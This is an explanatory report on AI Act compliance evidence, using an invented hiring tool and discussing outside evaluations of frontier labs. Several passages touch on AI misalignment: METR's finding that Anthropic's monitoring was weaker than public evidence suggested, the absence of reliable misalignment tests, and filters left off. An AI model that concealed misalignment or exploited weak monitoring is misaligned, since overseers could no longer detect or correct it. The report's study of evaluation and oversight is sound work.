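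The third finding would be the most troublesome in Europe. Under the Code, a provider must justify its decision to accept a risk, so it could fail to comply even if the risk later turned out to be tiny. A provider would reply that Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation and that nobody has a reliable test for misalignment. This is a reasonable defence of its methods but a weaker one of its decision to release the model, because the safety margin exists to cover what the best available tests cannot detect.

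In California, the result would depend more on how the company worded its framework. The company could keep a promise to "assess misalignment before release" with weak tests, but a promise to rule out misalignment would be almost impossible to keep. SB 53 also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but overconfident risk report might well be lawful.

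Jurkovic and colleagues saw Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. SB 53 allows companies to withhold trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents it requires if they describe and justify the omissions and keep the full text. In Europe, the AI Office could demand the missing examples under Article 91.

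### Access and independence of outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can only be as thorough as its access allows. METR based its October review on a single document. It had more varied evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, but most of it came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had access to the model for 10 business days to run its own tests.

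Anthropic changed these terms on 15 October. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

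OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

| Evaluation | What the evaluators could use | What the company could do to the text |
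|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Anthropic's test results and answers; the model for 10 business days | Review and edit it |
| METR on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact it; Anthropic did neither |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic, November | Extensive internal data | Redact it; Anthropic removed much of the evidence |
| OpenAI's four assessors, from November | Material within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

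The third row shows that redaction can limit what evaluators publish even without a veto. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their most general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

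Readers of the assessment know METR's conclusion and roughly what is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning. They have to trust METR's judgment, even though METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The AI Office, by contrast, could use its legal powers to demand the original documents and, if they were not enough, carry out its own evaluation.

Access also doesn't make an evaluator independent. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally, and METR did its Mythos work without payment. Even so, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that accountants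 with such connections would have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges also considers METR's staff too small and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

METR's published work answers part of this criticism. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have called the company's evidence far from adequate or suggested that its models might have crossed a warning threshold. But these examples don't show whether METR softened other findings, and they don't resolve its lack of authority over Anthropic. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for a public body, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their questions.

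The AI Act lets the AI Office combine technical skill with legal authority by appointing independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. These experts would have the Office's right of access, and the provider could not edit their report to the Office. However, many people qualified to do this work already work for or with AI companies. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If a second team could repeat a test and get the same result, it would matter less who ran the first one.

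## Documenting the evidence

An outside team can repeat a test only if the people who ran it wrote down exactly what they did. The provider of the hiring tool must keep such records anyway, because Articles 11, 12, 13 and 17 of the AI Act require documentation for every high-risk system. Evaluators use the records to check whether a result is correct, while legal reviewers use them to find out who knew about a weakness, who accepted it and which company is responsible for the consequences.

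### What the provider must record

Article 11 requires the provider to write the technical documentation before release and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, starting with the intended purpose, the version and its relation to earlier versions. The provider must explain its design choices and say where the training data came from and how it labelled them. It must also describe the test data and the metrics, explain why those metrics suit the system, and include test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. The European Union's Digital Omnibus simplified these duties for small and medium-sized firms and for slightly larger ones, known as small mid-caps.

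Article 12 requires the hiring tool to log events automatically, so that the provider and the employer can spot risks and monitor how the tool works. The article specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, so the provider must decide what the hiring tool logs.

The instructions for deployers under Article 13 cover the tool's intended purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and how to interpret the scores. They also help to divide responsibility between the provider and the deployer. An employer that uses the tool to rank bricklayers, even though the instructions exclude skilled trades, has ignored them. But if the provider knew that the tool performed poorly for skilled trades and left this out of the instructions, the employer had no way of knowing.

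Article 17 concerns the provider more than the product. It requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and changing its AI systems, handling data and dealing with authorities. These must include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff.

| Record | What an evaluator needs from it | What a legal reviewer needs from it | Minimum time kept |
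|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Exact version, test data, code, settings and metric | Who approved each decision, and when | 10 years after release |
| Logs | The CV as the tool read it, the version and the score | Whether a recruiter opened the application before rejecting it | 6 months |
| Instructions | Conditions under which the stated accuracy holds | Which warnings the employer received | 10 years, as part of the technical documentation |
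| Quality management system | When tests must be repeated, and by which procedure | Who was responsible for each task | 10 years after release |

Suppose that an employer rejects an applicant in January 2028 and an authority starts to investigate in October. The provider will still have its test reports, which it must keep for ten years, but the log that shows what the tool did with this person's CV may be gone, because the minimum period for logs is six months. The Act also requires a period that suits the system's purpose, so the provider could justify keeping logs for longer. However, data protection law favours shorter retention because the logs contain personal data.

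The same conflict affects test data. The 1,000 applications in the accuracy test are real people's CVs, and the provider may have to delete them long before the ten years are over. In that case, it should at least keep the code, the counts for each group and a description of how it drew the sample.

With the original data, an evaluator can rerun the test on the same version and should get 910 right answers again, unless the tool gives varying answers to identical input. Without the data, the evaluator has to draw a new sample by the same method, and chance alone will change the result:

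standard error of the difference = √2 × 0.9 ≈ 1.3 percentage points

Two samples of 1,000 could easily differ by up to 2.5 percentage points. A second result of 89% would be consistent with the first result of 91%, but 85% would suggest that the tool, the applicants or the method had changed.

### From a claim to its evidence

A provider could supply every item that Annex IV of the AI Act requires without explaining how they show that its system complies. Engineers in fields such as rail and nuclear power solve this problem with an assurance case, which states a claim, the argument for it, the evidence behind the argument and the conditions under which the claim would fail. The Act does not require this format, but it suits a duty like Article 15, where a test score alone doesn't show whether the system complies.

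The table shows one entry for the hiring tool. Before the test, the provider decided that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be at least 90% in each group of occupations.

| Part of the entry | Content (all invented) |
|---|---|
| Duty | Article 15, appropriate level of accuracy |
| Claim | For office posts in Germany, and CVs in a supported format, the tool gives the same verdict as the expert panel on at least 90% of applications |
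| Argument | The panel judged suitability without seeing names or scores; the sample resembles the applications that employers receive; experienced recruiters agree with the panel on 88% |
| Evidence | Test of 14 September 2027 on 1,000 applications: 910 right in total, and 705 of 750 for office posts (94%; interval 92.3% to 95.7%) |
| Software version | 4.2.0, with fixed versions of the model and the file reader |
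| Known limits | Skilled trades: 205 of 250 right (82%), so the instructions exclude them. Same 1,000 CVs in an unsupported format: 860 right |
| The claim fails if | A component changes without a new test; test applications turn up in the training data; a later sample of office applications falls below the threshold |
| Signed | M. Keller, head of testing, 20 September 2027; A. Brandt, managing director, who accepted the known limits on 27 September |

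Recording only the total would have hidden the weakness in skilled trades. Annex IV does not list the groups for which the provider must give accuracy figures, so the provider should keep the result for each application for as long as the law allows. Anyone who later wants the accuracy for applicants over 55 can then calculate it from those results, which would be impossible from an average.

The entry also makes it easier to see where people disagree. An evaluator who doubts the claim will examine the sample and the counts, while a lawyer may accept all the numbers but object to the argument, for example to the choice of recruiters as the standard of comparison.

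By signing, Keller confirms that the test took place as described, and Brandt accepts the weaknesses on the company's behalf. The legal duty doesn't pass to either of them. It stays with the company, which as provider takes responsibility for compliance when it draws up the EU declaration of conformity, the formal statement that the system meets the requirements. But if only a junior engineer had signed, a legal reviewer would ask whether anyone with the power to stop the release had seen the 82%.

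One weakness of an assurance case is that its author usually wants the claim to be true. The row on how the claim could fail offers some protection if the conditions it lists are specific enough to check. It works better if a colleague who did not build the tool adds to the list.

### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286:2026, the first European standard written for the AI Act, deals mainly with quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. The Official Journal published the standard's reference on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Providers can now rely on the presumption of conformity, which depends on that publication.

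CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) is a draft standard released for comment in October, and the final text may differ in places. It requires the provider to turn its legal duties into verifiable requirements. Test plans must set numerical limits or other verifiable criteria for accepting a result, and describe the conditions precisely enough for others to reproduce the test. Each version of a system must be traceable to its instructions, its written evidence and the companies that received it. For a recruitment tool, the draft also recommends consulting workers and their representatives about which effects to investigate.

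Many companies are already certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for AI management. It applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, and lets each one set its objectives largely according to its own aims. By contrast, StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* entry describes EN 18286 as intended mainly for organisations that put high-risk systems on the market or into service. The draft standard defines quality as compliance with the law, and the risks it addresses are those to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It also requires a strategy for legal compliance, and its comparison table lists no counterpart to this requirement in ISO/IEC 42001.

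The two standards still have much in common. For example, the draft's clause on documenting faults in the management system is identical to the one in ISO/IEC 42001. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can therefore reuse many of its procedures, but its certificate creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

An annex to EN 18286 lists the legal provisions the standard covers. In the draft, these are Article 17(1), the first sentence of Article 11(1), and Article 72 on monitoring after sale. The published annex may be narrower, so a provider relying on the standard for monitoring should check it. The first sentence of Article 11(1) requires only that the provider write the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. The standard does not cover whether the contents of that documentation satisfy Annex IV, or any of the requirements in Articles 12 to 15.

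Some publicity for the standard suggests a wider effect. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard "changes everything". BSI, the British standards institute, says it provides "presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act", without limiting this to particular articles. An employer that read this in a sales brochure might conclude that the hiring tool had passed an accuracy test.

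A sound management system cannot show that a tool works well, because the provider chooses the limits itself. Suppose the provider sells a second tool that ranks applicants for apprenticeships and agrees with an expert panel on only 70% of applications. If the provider had set the threshold at 65%, recorded its reasons and followed every procedure, this tool would pass, and the same well-run company could sell both. The draft also requires the management system's documentation to be common to all the provider's systems, so an auditor could read all of it without learning how well either tool works.

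The standard is still useful. A company that honestly follows it will test the second tool, discover the 70% figure and have to name someone who accepts it. An authority can then question that decision. Companies without such procedures may never learn the figure.

Under the draft, where no cited standard fully covers a requirement, the provider must document the gap, justify its own method and supply objective evidence that the system meets the requirement. Until the other standards appear, this applies to the hiring tool's accuracy, robustness, data and human oversight.

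### Evidence that is complete, current and attestable

Even a well-organised file can lead to the wrong conclusion if a relevant fact is missing. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, analyse this problem for software that would continuously check AI systems against the law and repair any faults it found. They think such software is inevitable because people cannot keep up with systems that change so often, and they cite an estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of a system's cost. Their paper presents a design but no working program, though its requirements for evidence apply equally to human reviewers.

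The evidence must be complete because an omission can hide a breach. In an invented example, 100 hiring tools go through an automated check, and 30 of them break the law because they perform badly for one group of applicants. Half of those 30 files leave out the results for that group. A program that looks only for signs of a breach will find none in these 15 files and will clear the tools:

share of "compliant" findings that are correct = 70 ÷ (70 + 15) ≈ 82%

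Marino and Lane consider false findings of compliance especially harmful, since nobody repairs a fault that the check has missed. To avoid them, a program could require positive evidence for every duty, but it would then reject some good tools that have too little documentation. Their design allows only two findings, compliance and non-compliance. Adding a third, "not enough evidence", would be more honest and would let the provider know what to add.

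Complete documentation also includes facts that no performance test reveals. For example, a checker needs the system's intended purpose to determine which rules apply. The checker should also report more than a single overall score like the one COMPL-AI produces, because a finding is useful only if it identifies the dataset at fault and the provision it violates.

The evidence must also be current. Marino and Lane warn that information even a fraction of a second old increases the risk of error. That standard makes sense for detecting a cyberattack, but most of the evidence in the hiring tool's file only needs to match the version in use. Even that can be hard. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, did not reflect that some of the company's filters were off.

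The third requirement is that the evidence be attestable, meaning that somebody can verify it without simply trusting its source. This is difficult when a supplier will not let outsiders see its model or data. Marino and Lane describe verification without direct access as an open problem for which researchers are trying several methods. One approach is to run the test inside protected computer hardware, which then signs a statement recording which program processed which files. The provider of the hiring tool could use such a statement to confirm that a supplier's result belongs to the model it is renting. The statement would not show that the test was any good, because the hardware would certify the calculation even if the panel's verdicts were prejudiced.

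### How files mislead

Gaps appear to be common in the public documentation of large models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, scored major developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Developers disclosed least about their training data, the computation they used, and what happened after release.

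The index had changed some of its questions and added companies, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the same developers became more secretive. The index also measures what companies publish, and an authority can demand much more. But a small provider that builds on one of these models cannot, and may have to write its own file from public information and whatever it receives under its contract.

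Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs, with an exception for some free and open-source components. Companies that sell general-purpose models must also document what their models can and cannot do, but they don't have to hand over their test data. If the model's supplier reports an accuracy of 93% and refuses to show the test, the provider should record the figure as the supplier's statement, along with the date of its request and the reply. The provider must then test the assembled tool itself. CEN-CENELEC's draft of EN 18286 leaves the provider responsible for everything it outsources, so it would be hard for the provider to justify missing evidence by saying that a supplier withheld it.

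Results from an older version are harder to notice because nothing in them is false. The manual may correctly report 94% for version 4.2.0 while employers are using 4.5.0. The draft requires providers to link each version of a system to its documentation, but only recommends linking it to the exact models and datasets inside it. A provider could document version 4.2 as the draft requires and still not know which model produced the result. The hiring tool's provider should treat the recommendation as a requirement, because evaluators can't repeat a test without knowing which model to run.

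A provider could also write the specification after seeing the test results. If it saw 94% for office posts and then set the threshold at 90%, the finished file would look the same as one with a threshold set before testing. To prove that the specification came first, the provider could deposit a digital fingerprint of it with an outside body before testing begins. It should also keep the results of abandoned versions to show how many attempts came before the successful one.

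Later explanations are legitimate if the provider dates them and labels them as later explanations. But a legal reviewer will probably give more weight to an engineer's pre-release message saying that 82% in the trades is too low than to a polished justification written the following year.

### When an update requires a new assessment

Under the AI Act, a provider has to carry out a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The table applies this definition to the hiring tool.

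| Change | Probable classification |
|---|---|
| Correcting a spelling mistake on the recruiter's screen | Not substantial, because compliance is unaffected |
| Monthly retraining within limits set in the first assessment | Not substantial, as long as the results stay within the limits |
| Replacing the model with an unplanned successor | Substantial if it affects compliance, which new tests help to establish |
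| Offering the tool for decisions on promotions | Substantial, because the intended purpose changes |

Replacing the model is the hardest change to classify. Tests might show that accuracy has stayed at 94% but many applicants now receive a different verdict, or that accuracy has improved to 96%. An evaluator can measure both, but the Act does not specify how large a change has to be before compliance is "affected", or whether an improvement counts. A legal reviewer has to decide, and the provider should record the reasons even if no new assessment is necessary. The draft of EN 18286 requires validation before release for smaller modifications too, so the new model would still need testing without a new assessment.

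A provider can avoid much of this trouble by planning changes in advance, particularly if its system keeps learning. In the draft, CEN-CENELEC suggests that the technical documentation describe the expected changes, how to tell versions apart, and the test methods and limits for accepting each update. It also suggests assessing the cumulative effect of the planned changes.

Suppose the hiring tool's plan lets each monthly update lower accuracy by up to half a percentage point from the month before. After a year, accuracy for office posts could have fallen from 94% to 88%, below the 90% that the provider claims, even though every update passed. The provider can prevent this by comparing each new version with the one it originally assessed.

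## How evaluators and legal reviewers reach their conclusions

An evaluator and a lawyer can read the same file on the hiring tool, agree on every fact in it and still disagree about whether the tool is ready for sale. The evaluator estimates how the tool will perform by generalising from a sample. The legal reviewer starts from a general rule and applies it to what one company did. The table compares how they would treat the file's accuracy test, in which the tool was right about 910 of 1,000 applications. (All figures for the tool below are invented.)

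| | Evaluator | Legal reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | How often will the tool agree with the expert panel on applications like these? | Is that level "appropriate" under Article 15, and did the provider tell employers about it? |
| Object examined | One version of the tool | The tool, the provider's conduct and the wording of the law |
| Evidence | Results that another team could reproduce | Test reports, and also contracts, emails, signatures and witnesses |
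| Uncertainty | Gives an interval, and narrows it with more data | Decides whether the evidence is enough for the case at hand |
| Who must prove what | Whoever makes a claim about the tool supports it | The law assigns the task, sometimes to one side and then the other |
| End of the inquiry | None, because a better test can overturn the result | A decision that nobody can appeal any longer |
| Effect of a mistake | A wrong estimate, which a later test can correct | An unlawful product on sale, or a lawful one off the market |

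A single event matters much more to the lawyer than to the evaluator. If the tool wrongly rejects one bookkeeper, the evaluator adds one error to the count, but a lawyer may build a case on that rejection. An email in which a manager dismisses a known fault can also be decisive in court, although it has no effect on the error rate.

The work of evaluators and legal reviewers overlaps somewhat. Evaluators make value judgments when they define a "suitable" applicant, and courts use statistics in discrimination cases. But the two professions end their analysis at different points, so a provider that employs only one of them will probably miss problems the other would find.

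### How lawyers interpret an unclear duty

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published on 28 October, works out what Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires. The commitment covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. Measure 8.1 requires the provider to define and allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The other two measures require the provider to give the people who hold these responsibilities enough resources and to promote a healthy risk culture.

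The study uses three common methods of interpretation. Literal interpretation is based on the ordinary meaning of the words, systematic interpretation on the surrounding text and related law, and teleological (purposive) interpretation on the rule's purpose. It also considers two principles of EU law. Proportionality requires a burden to be suitable and necessary for its aim, and not excessive. *Effet utile* means preferring a reading that gives the rule some practical effect.

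A hypothetical case shows how the methods work together. A model developer with 30 employees makes its head of research responsible for both managing risks (risk ownership) and confirming that the company manages them properly (risk assurance).

- **Literal:** the word "allocate" does not prevent the company from giving one person two responsibilities.
- **Systematic:** Measure 8.1 lists ownership and assurance separately, which suggests that they are different jobs.
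- **Purposive:** assurance is there to catch the owner's mistakes, and people are bad at catching their own.
- **Proportionality:** a company of this size can hardly be expected to set up an audit department.
- ***Effet utile*:** if the owner could always provide the assurance, assurance would be an empty title.

A reviewer might conclude that the developer can combine some of the roles but needs somebody outside the research team for assurance, perhaps a part-time auditor. An experiment could not have produced this conclusion, because the measure concerns how the company divides responsibility. An evaluator could count the risks that the head of research had overlooked, and a high count would strengthen the case for outside assurance, but a count of zero would not show that it is unnecessary.

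The Commission's study ends with practical priorities and, for Measure 8.1, a detailed checklist that also draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. Engineers will find the checklist easier to use than the legal analysis, but completing it does not guarantee compliance. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, even following the Code itself is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

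### Who loses when the evidence is unclear

Lawyers cannot always wait for better data, so they need a rule for who loses if the facts stay uncertain. This rule, the burden of proof, can matter more than the test result.

Suppose the hiring tool must be right about at least 90% of applications. If it is right about 910 out of 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 89.2% to 92.8%. If both sides had to prove their case at this level of confidence, the provider could not show that the tool reaches 90%, and an authority could not show that it falls short.

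| Right answers out of 1,000 | If the provider must prove at least 90% | If the authority must prove less than 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 918 or more | The provider succeeds | The authority fails |
| 880 to 917 | The provider fails | The authority fails |
| 879 or fewer | The provider fails | The authority succeeds |

American civil courts generally ask whether a fact is more likely than not, and courts do not normally require 95% confidence. If every true accuracy rate was equally plausible before the test, 910 right answers make it roughly 85% likely that the tool's true accuracy is at least 90%. A court could therefore accept a claim that an evaluator would call unproven. METR drew the same distinction when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, agreeing that the risk was probably low but finding the evidence inadequate.

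Who bears the burden of proof depends on the proceeding. Under Article 16 of the AI Act, a provider must demonstrate that its system meets the requirements when an authority makes a reasoned request. A provider that has followed a cited harmonised standard is presumed to conform. Providers of general-purpose models have no such standard yet. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity.

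An authority that wants to fine a provider must normally prove the breach. In a European discrimination case, a rejected applicant must first present facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none. The same accuracy report could therefore fail to satisfy an authority's request and still be too weak to justify a fine.

More testing would often resolve the doubt. If the tool were right about 91% of 4,000 applications, the interval would run from 90.1% to 91.9%, and the provider would have its proof. At €10 of expert time per application, the extra 3,000 would cost €30,000. An evaluator can calculate that cost but can't determine whether the provider can reasonably be required by law to pay it. A lawyer would weigh the cost against what is at stake, and would probably be more willing to expect it of a provider with hundreds of customers than of a start-up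 with three.

### Conformity assessment before and after sale

The provider of the hiring tool carries out its own conformity assessment, which Annex VI calls internal control. It has to make three checks:

1. Its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. The technical documentation shows that the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
3. The way it designed the tool, and its plan for monitoring it after sale, match that documentation.

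If all three checks succeed, the provider signs the EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. Annex VI has no separate step for running the tool. Test results enter the assessment through the technical documentation, so assessors who only read that documentation can miss a weak test.

The provider of a biometric system, such as remote face recognition, may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. None exist yet, so the provider would need an outside body. Under Annex VII, this body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can obtain the training and test data. It may ask for further tests, and must run its own if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can inspect the trained model only when other means have proved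 insufficient. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. A certificate for a system listed in Annex III lasts at most four years and can be renewed after a new assessment.

An outside body provides a second review, but the provider usually chooses that body and pays its fees. The AI Act tries to limit the resulting pressure on the body with rules on independence. AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots, generally goes through the assessment procedure in the product's own safety law. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, the Commission can now limit the AI Act's requirements where a sector's own law protects people at least as well as the Act does.

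Neither kind of assessment binds the market surveillance authority. After the hiring tool is sold, the authority can demand its documentation, its logs and full access to the training and test data. It can obtain the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and if tests and checks based on the other material have been exhausted or proved insufficient. If an equality body cannot tell from the documents whether the tool discriminates, it can ask the authority to organise a technical test, and the provider does not choose the question that the test addresses.

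### Compliant systems that still present a risk

Article 82 of the Act covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still endanger health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. A market surveillance authority that finds such a danger must require the company to remove the risk within a period the authority can set. The Commission then reviews whether the national measure was justified. EU product law has long had similar clauses, because nobody can anticipate every danger when writing requirements.

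The hiring tool could become such a case. When the provider had three customers, it assessed the risk that the tool would misjudge someone and reasonably accepted it, because that person could apply elsewhere. Two years later, 40 of the main employers in one city use the tool, so an accountant whose CV it misreads gets a low score from all 40. Although the tool's results still match the panel's on 94% of office applications and the provider has kept all its procedures, an authority might conclude that the tool threatens some people's access to work. It could then require the provider to act, for example by having recruiters read a random selection of low-ranked applications.

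The provider would not have broken the law by selling the tool, so the authority could not fine it for that, although ignoring the order could be a breach. Article 83 covers roughly the reverse situation. A provider that forgets the CE marking or the declaration of conformity must correct the omission even if its system is harmless.

A legal reviewer therefore cannot read compliance off the test results, or safety off the declaration. The hiring tool could end up in any of four positions:

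| | The provider complies | The provider does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| **Good test results** | The tool is right about 94% of office applications. Recruiters can open every application, overrule the ranking and stop the tool. | The tool is also right about 94%, but it rejects everyone below the top 20 automatically, and recruiters cannot intervene. This breaches Article 14 on human oversight. |
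| **Poor test results** | For rare specialist posts, the tool finds only 60% of suitable applicants. Experienced recruiters find 58%, and no rival product does better. The manual gives the figure and tells employers to read every application for such posts. | The tool misreads CVs from software that blind people use. The provider knew, had a cheap remedy and left the fault out of the manual. This breaches Articles 13 and 15, and may be discrimination. |

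If the tool rejects people without the possibility of human intervention, raising its accuracy from 94% to 97% does not fix the breach. The provider has to change the screen and the procedure. An engineer who sees only the accuracy report would have no reason to suspect a problem.

The specialist posts are the most debatable case. Disclosure alone would not be enough, since a provider cannot make a bad product lawful by describing it accurately. The main justification is the comparison with recruiters and rivals, because "appropriate" depends partly on the state of the art. If a competitor reached 80% next year, the provider would have to find a new justification or improve the tool.

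### How far legal experts agree

Evaluators routinely measure how often two people give the same verdict. Hardly anyone had done this for legal reviews under the AI Act before *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), which asked legal experts to rate technical documentation and then tested whether language models gave similar ratings.

Companies keep their real files confidential, so the researchers had a language model write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems. The excerpts covered eight uses, including hiring, and each dealt with Article 9, 10, 12, 14 or 15. The researchers steered a third of them towards compliance and planted a subtle violation in the rest. Six people with legal training, from students to qualified lawyers, rated the excerpts. Each excerpt had three raters, who each spent about 20 minutes on it, rated the probability of compliance from 1 (very low)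 to 5 (very high), and gave their reasons.

The raters' agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from one rater who tended to score low and another who tended to score high. Without these two, alpha would have been 0.786. For one credit-scoring system, three experts gave ratings of 1, 5 and 5 under Article 9.

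The experts disagreed most about Article 10, on data, and Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, even though evaluators can supply the most numbers for these articles. Having more numbers apparently does not help experts agree when nobody has specified which values are good enough.

The researchers gave ten language models the same excerpts and compared each model's rating with the median of the three human ratings. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences much more than small ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, with a kappa of 0.863, and was within one point of the experts on 113 of the 120 excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini was weakest, at 0.624. It rated 54% of the excerpts as more compliant than the experts did and only 2% as less compliant, a dangerous tendency in a reviewer. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh,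 it became less lenient but agreed less with the experts overall.

Gemini's 0.863 and the lawyers' alpha of 0.651 are different statistics, and taking the middle of three ratings smooths out individual quirks, so the higher figure does not show that Gemini judges better than lawyers. Marino and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison on 60 excerpts, testing whether a model could replace one of three human raters. Gemini 2.5 Pro could replace any of the three, GPT-5 and Grok 4 could each replace two, and the other seven models could replace none.

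These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The larger doubt is about the benchmark's files, which do not test whether a reviewer notices that a provider has left out its results for one group of applicants. The researchers told the model that invented the violations not to use lies or missing details, because they wanted the faults to be in the systems themselves. Six compliance experts whom the researchers interviewed also described real assessments as a long exchange between lawyers, technical staff and regulators, with no agreed list of materials.

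*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) reports a newer test of legal knowledge, in which eight AI assistants answered 110 open questions about the Act with no file to review. OpenAI's gpt-5.5, with a simple tool to search for relevant passages, answered about 89% of the questions fully correctly. The best of five specialised products did about as well on that measure. Another language model graded the answers, and a human reviewer who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with all of them.

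Someone had to decide which answers counted as correct. One question asked whether software that detects patterns in past decisions, for a use listed in Annex III, is high-risk. The answer key required a clear no, and the grader rejected "not necessarily". Answers failed this criterion in 43 of 48 judgments. But "not necessarily" is easy to defend, because such software is high-risk if it profiles people. Virgolin and colleagues, who work for a regulatory consultancy and its AI subsidiary, accept that the criterion may partly reflect the preference of the person who wrote it. Evaluators need a fixed answer key to count correct answers, even though a good lawyer often answers that it depends.

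### Few studies compare lawyers with engineers

No published experiment appears to have given lawyers and engineers the same AI Act file and compared their conclusions. The account of their reasoning above therefore rests mainly on legal rules and on the methods each profession teaches. The available studies deal with neighbouring questions:

- *The Law Doesn't Work Like a Computer* (2024) surveyed and interviewed lawyers who work on software licences. Some found communication and trust with developers difficult, partly because developers did not see the value of legal advice. Developers might tell the story differently.
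- Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, had practitioners assess requirements taken from the Act. They saw some as matching their own priorities, some as things they already did, and some as paperwork.
- *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) asked five experts to rate requirements that a software tool had written for two open-source systems. The ratings were high, but some experts noted that subjective wording left open how much a provider had to do and how anyone would verify it.
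- *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) interviewed ten experts, five from industry and five academics, some of them from law. Ten people are too few for a comparison of professions.

Probably the most useful finding for the hiring tool's provider is Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos's warning that practitioners may treat requirements superficially unless they understand how compliance serves quality and protects users. Engineers who regard logging as paperwork will record whatever is easiest. They are more likely to keep the CV as the tool read it if they know that a rejected applicant may need the log to challenge a decision.

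### The Covenance pilot

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Every EU country must have access to at least one sandbox by 2 August 2027, a year later than originally planned. At the end, the authority writes an exit report. The company can use this report in its conformity assessment, but must still complete the assessment. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith does not risk a fine under the EU AI Act, but it is still liable for harm to others.

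Some sandboxes offer mainly legal advice, while others include structured testing. Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, built software for sandboxes that include testing. They argue that officials, testers, lawyers and product managers cannot all work from the same display of the results, so the software shows each of them the same evidence in a different way. It also keeps a log designed to reveal tampering, so the authority can check that nobody changed a result between the test and the report. Parts of the design have not yet been shown to work in a real sandbox.

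*MARLA* describes the wider process in five stages: map, assess, report, learn and adapt. Buscemi and colleagues tried it in a sandbox pilot with Covenance, the Italian start-up whose AI agent helps companies write data protection impact assessments. Legal experts from EUSAiR, an EU project that prepares sandboxes, stood in for the national authority.

| Stage | Purpose | In the Covenance pilot |
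|---|---|---|
| Map | Turn legal duties into tests | The agent was not high-risk, but Covenance asked for tests of accuracy and robustness under Article 15 anyway |
| Assess | Run the tests | Evaluators compared an American and a European language model in English, Italian and French, and attacked the agent |
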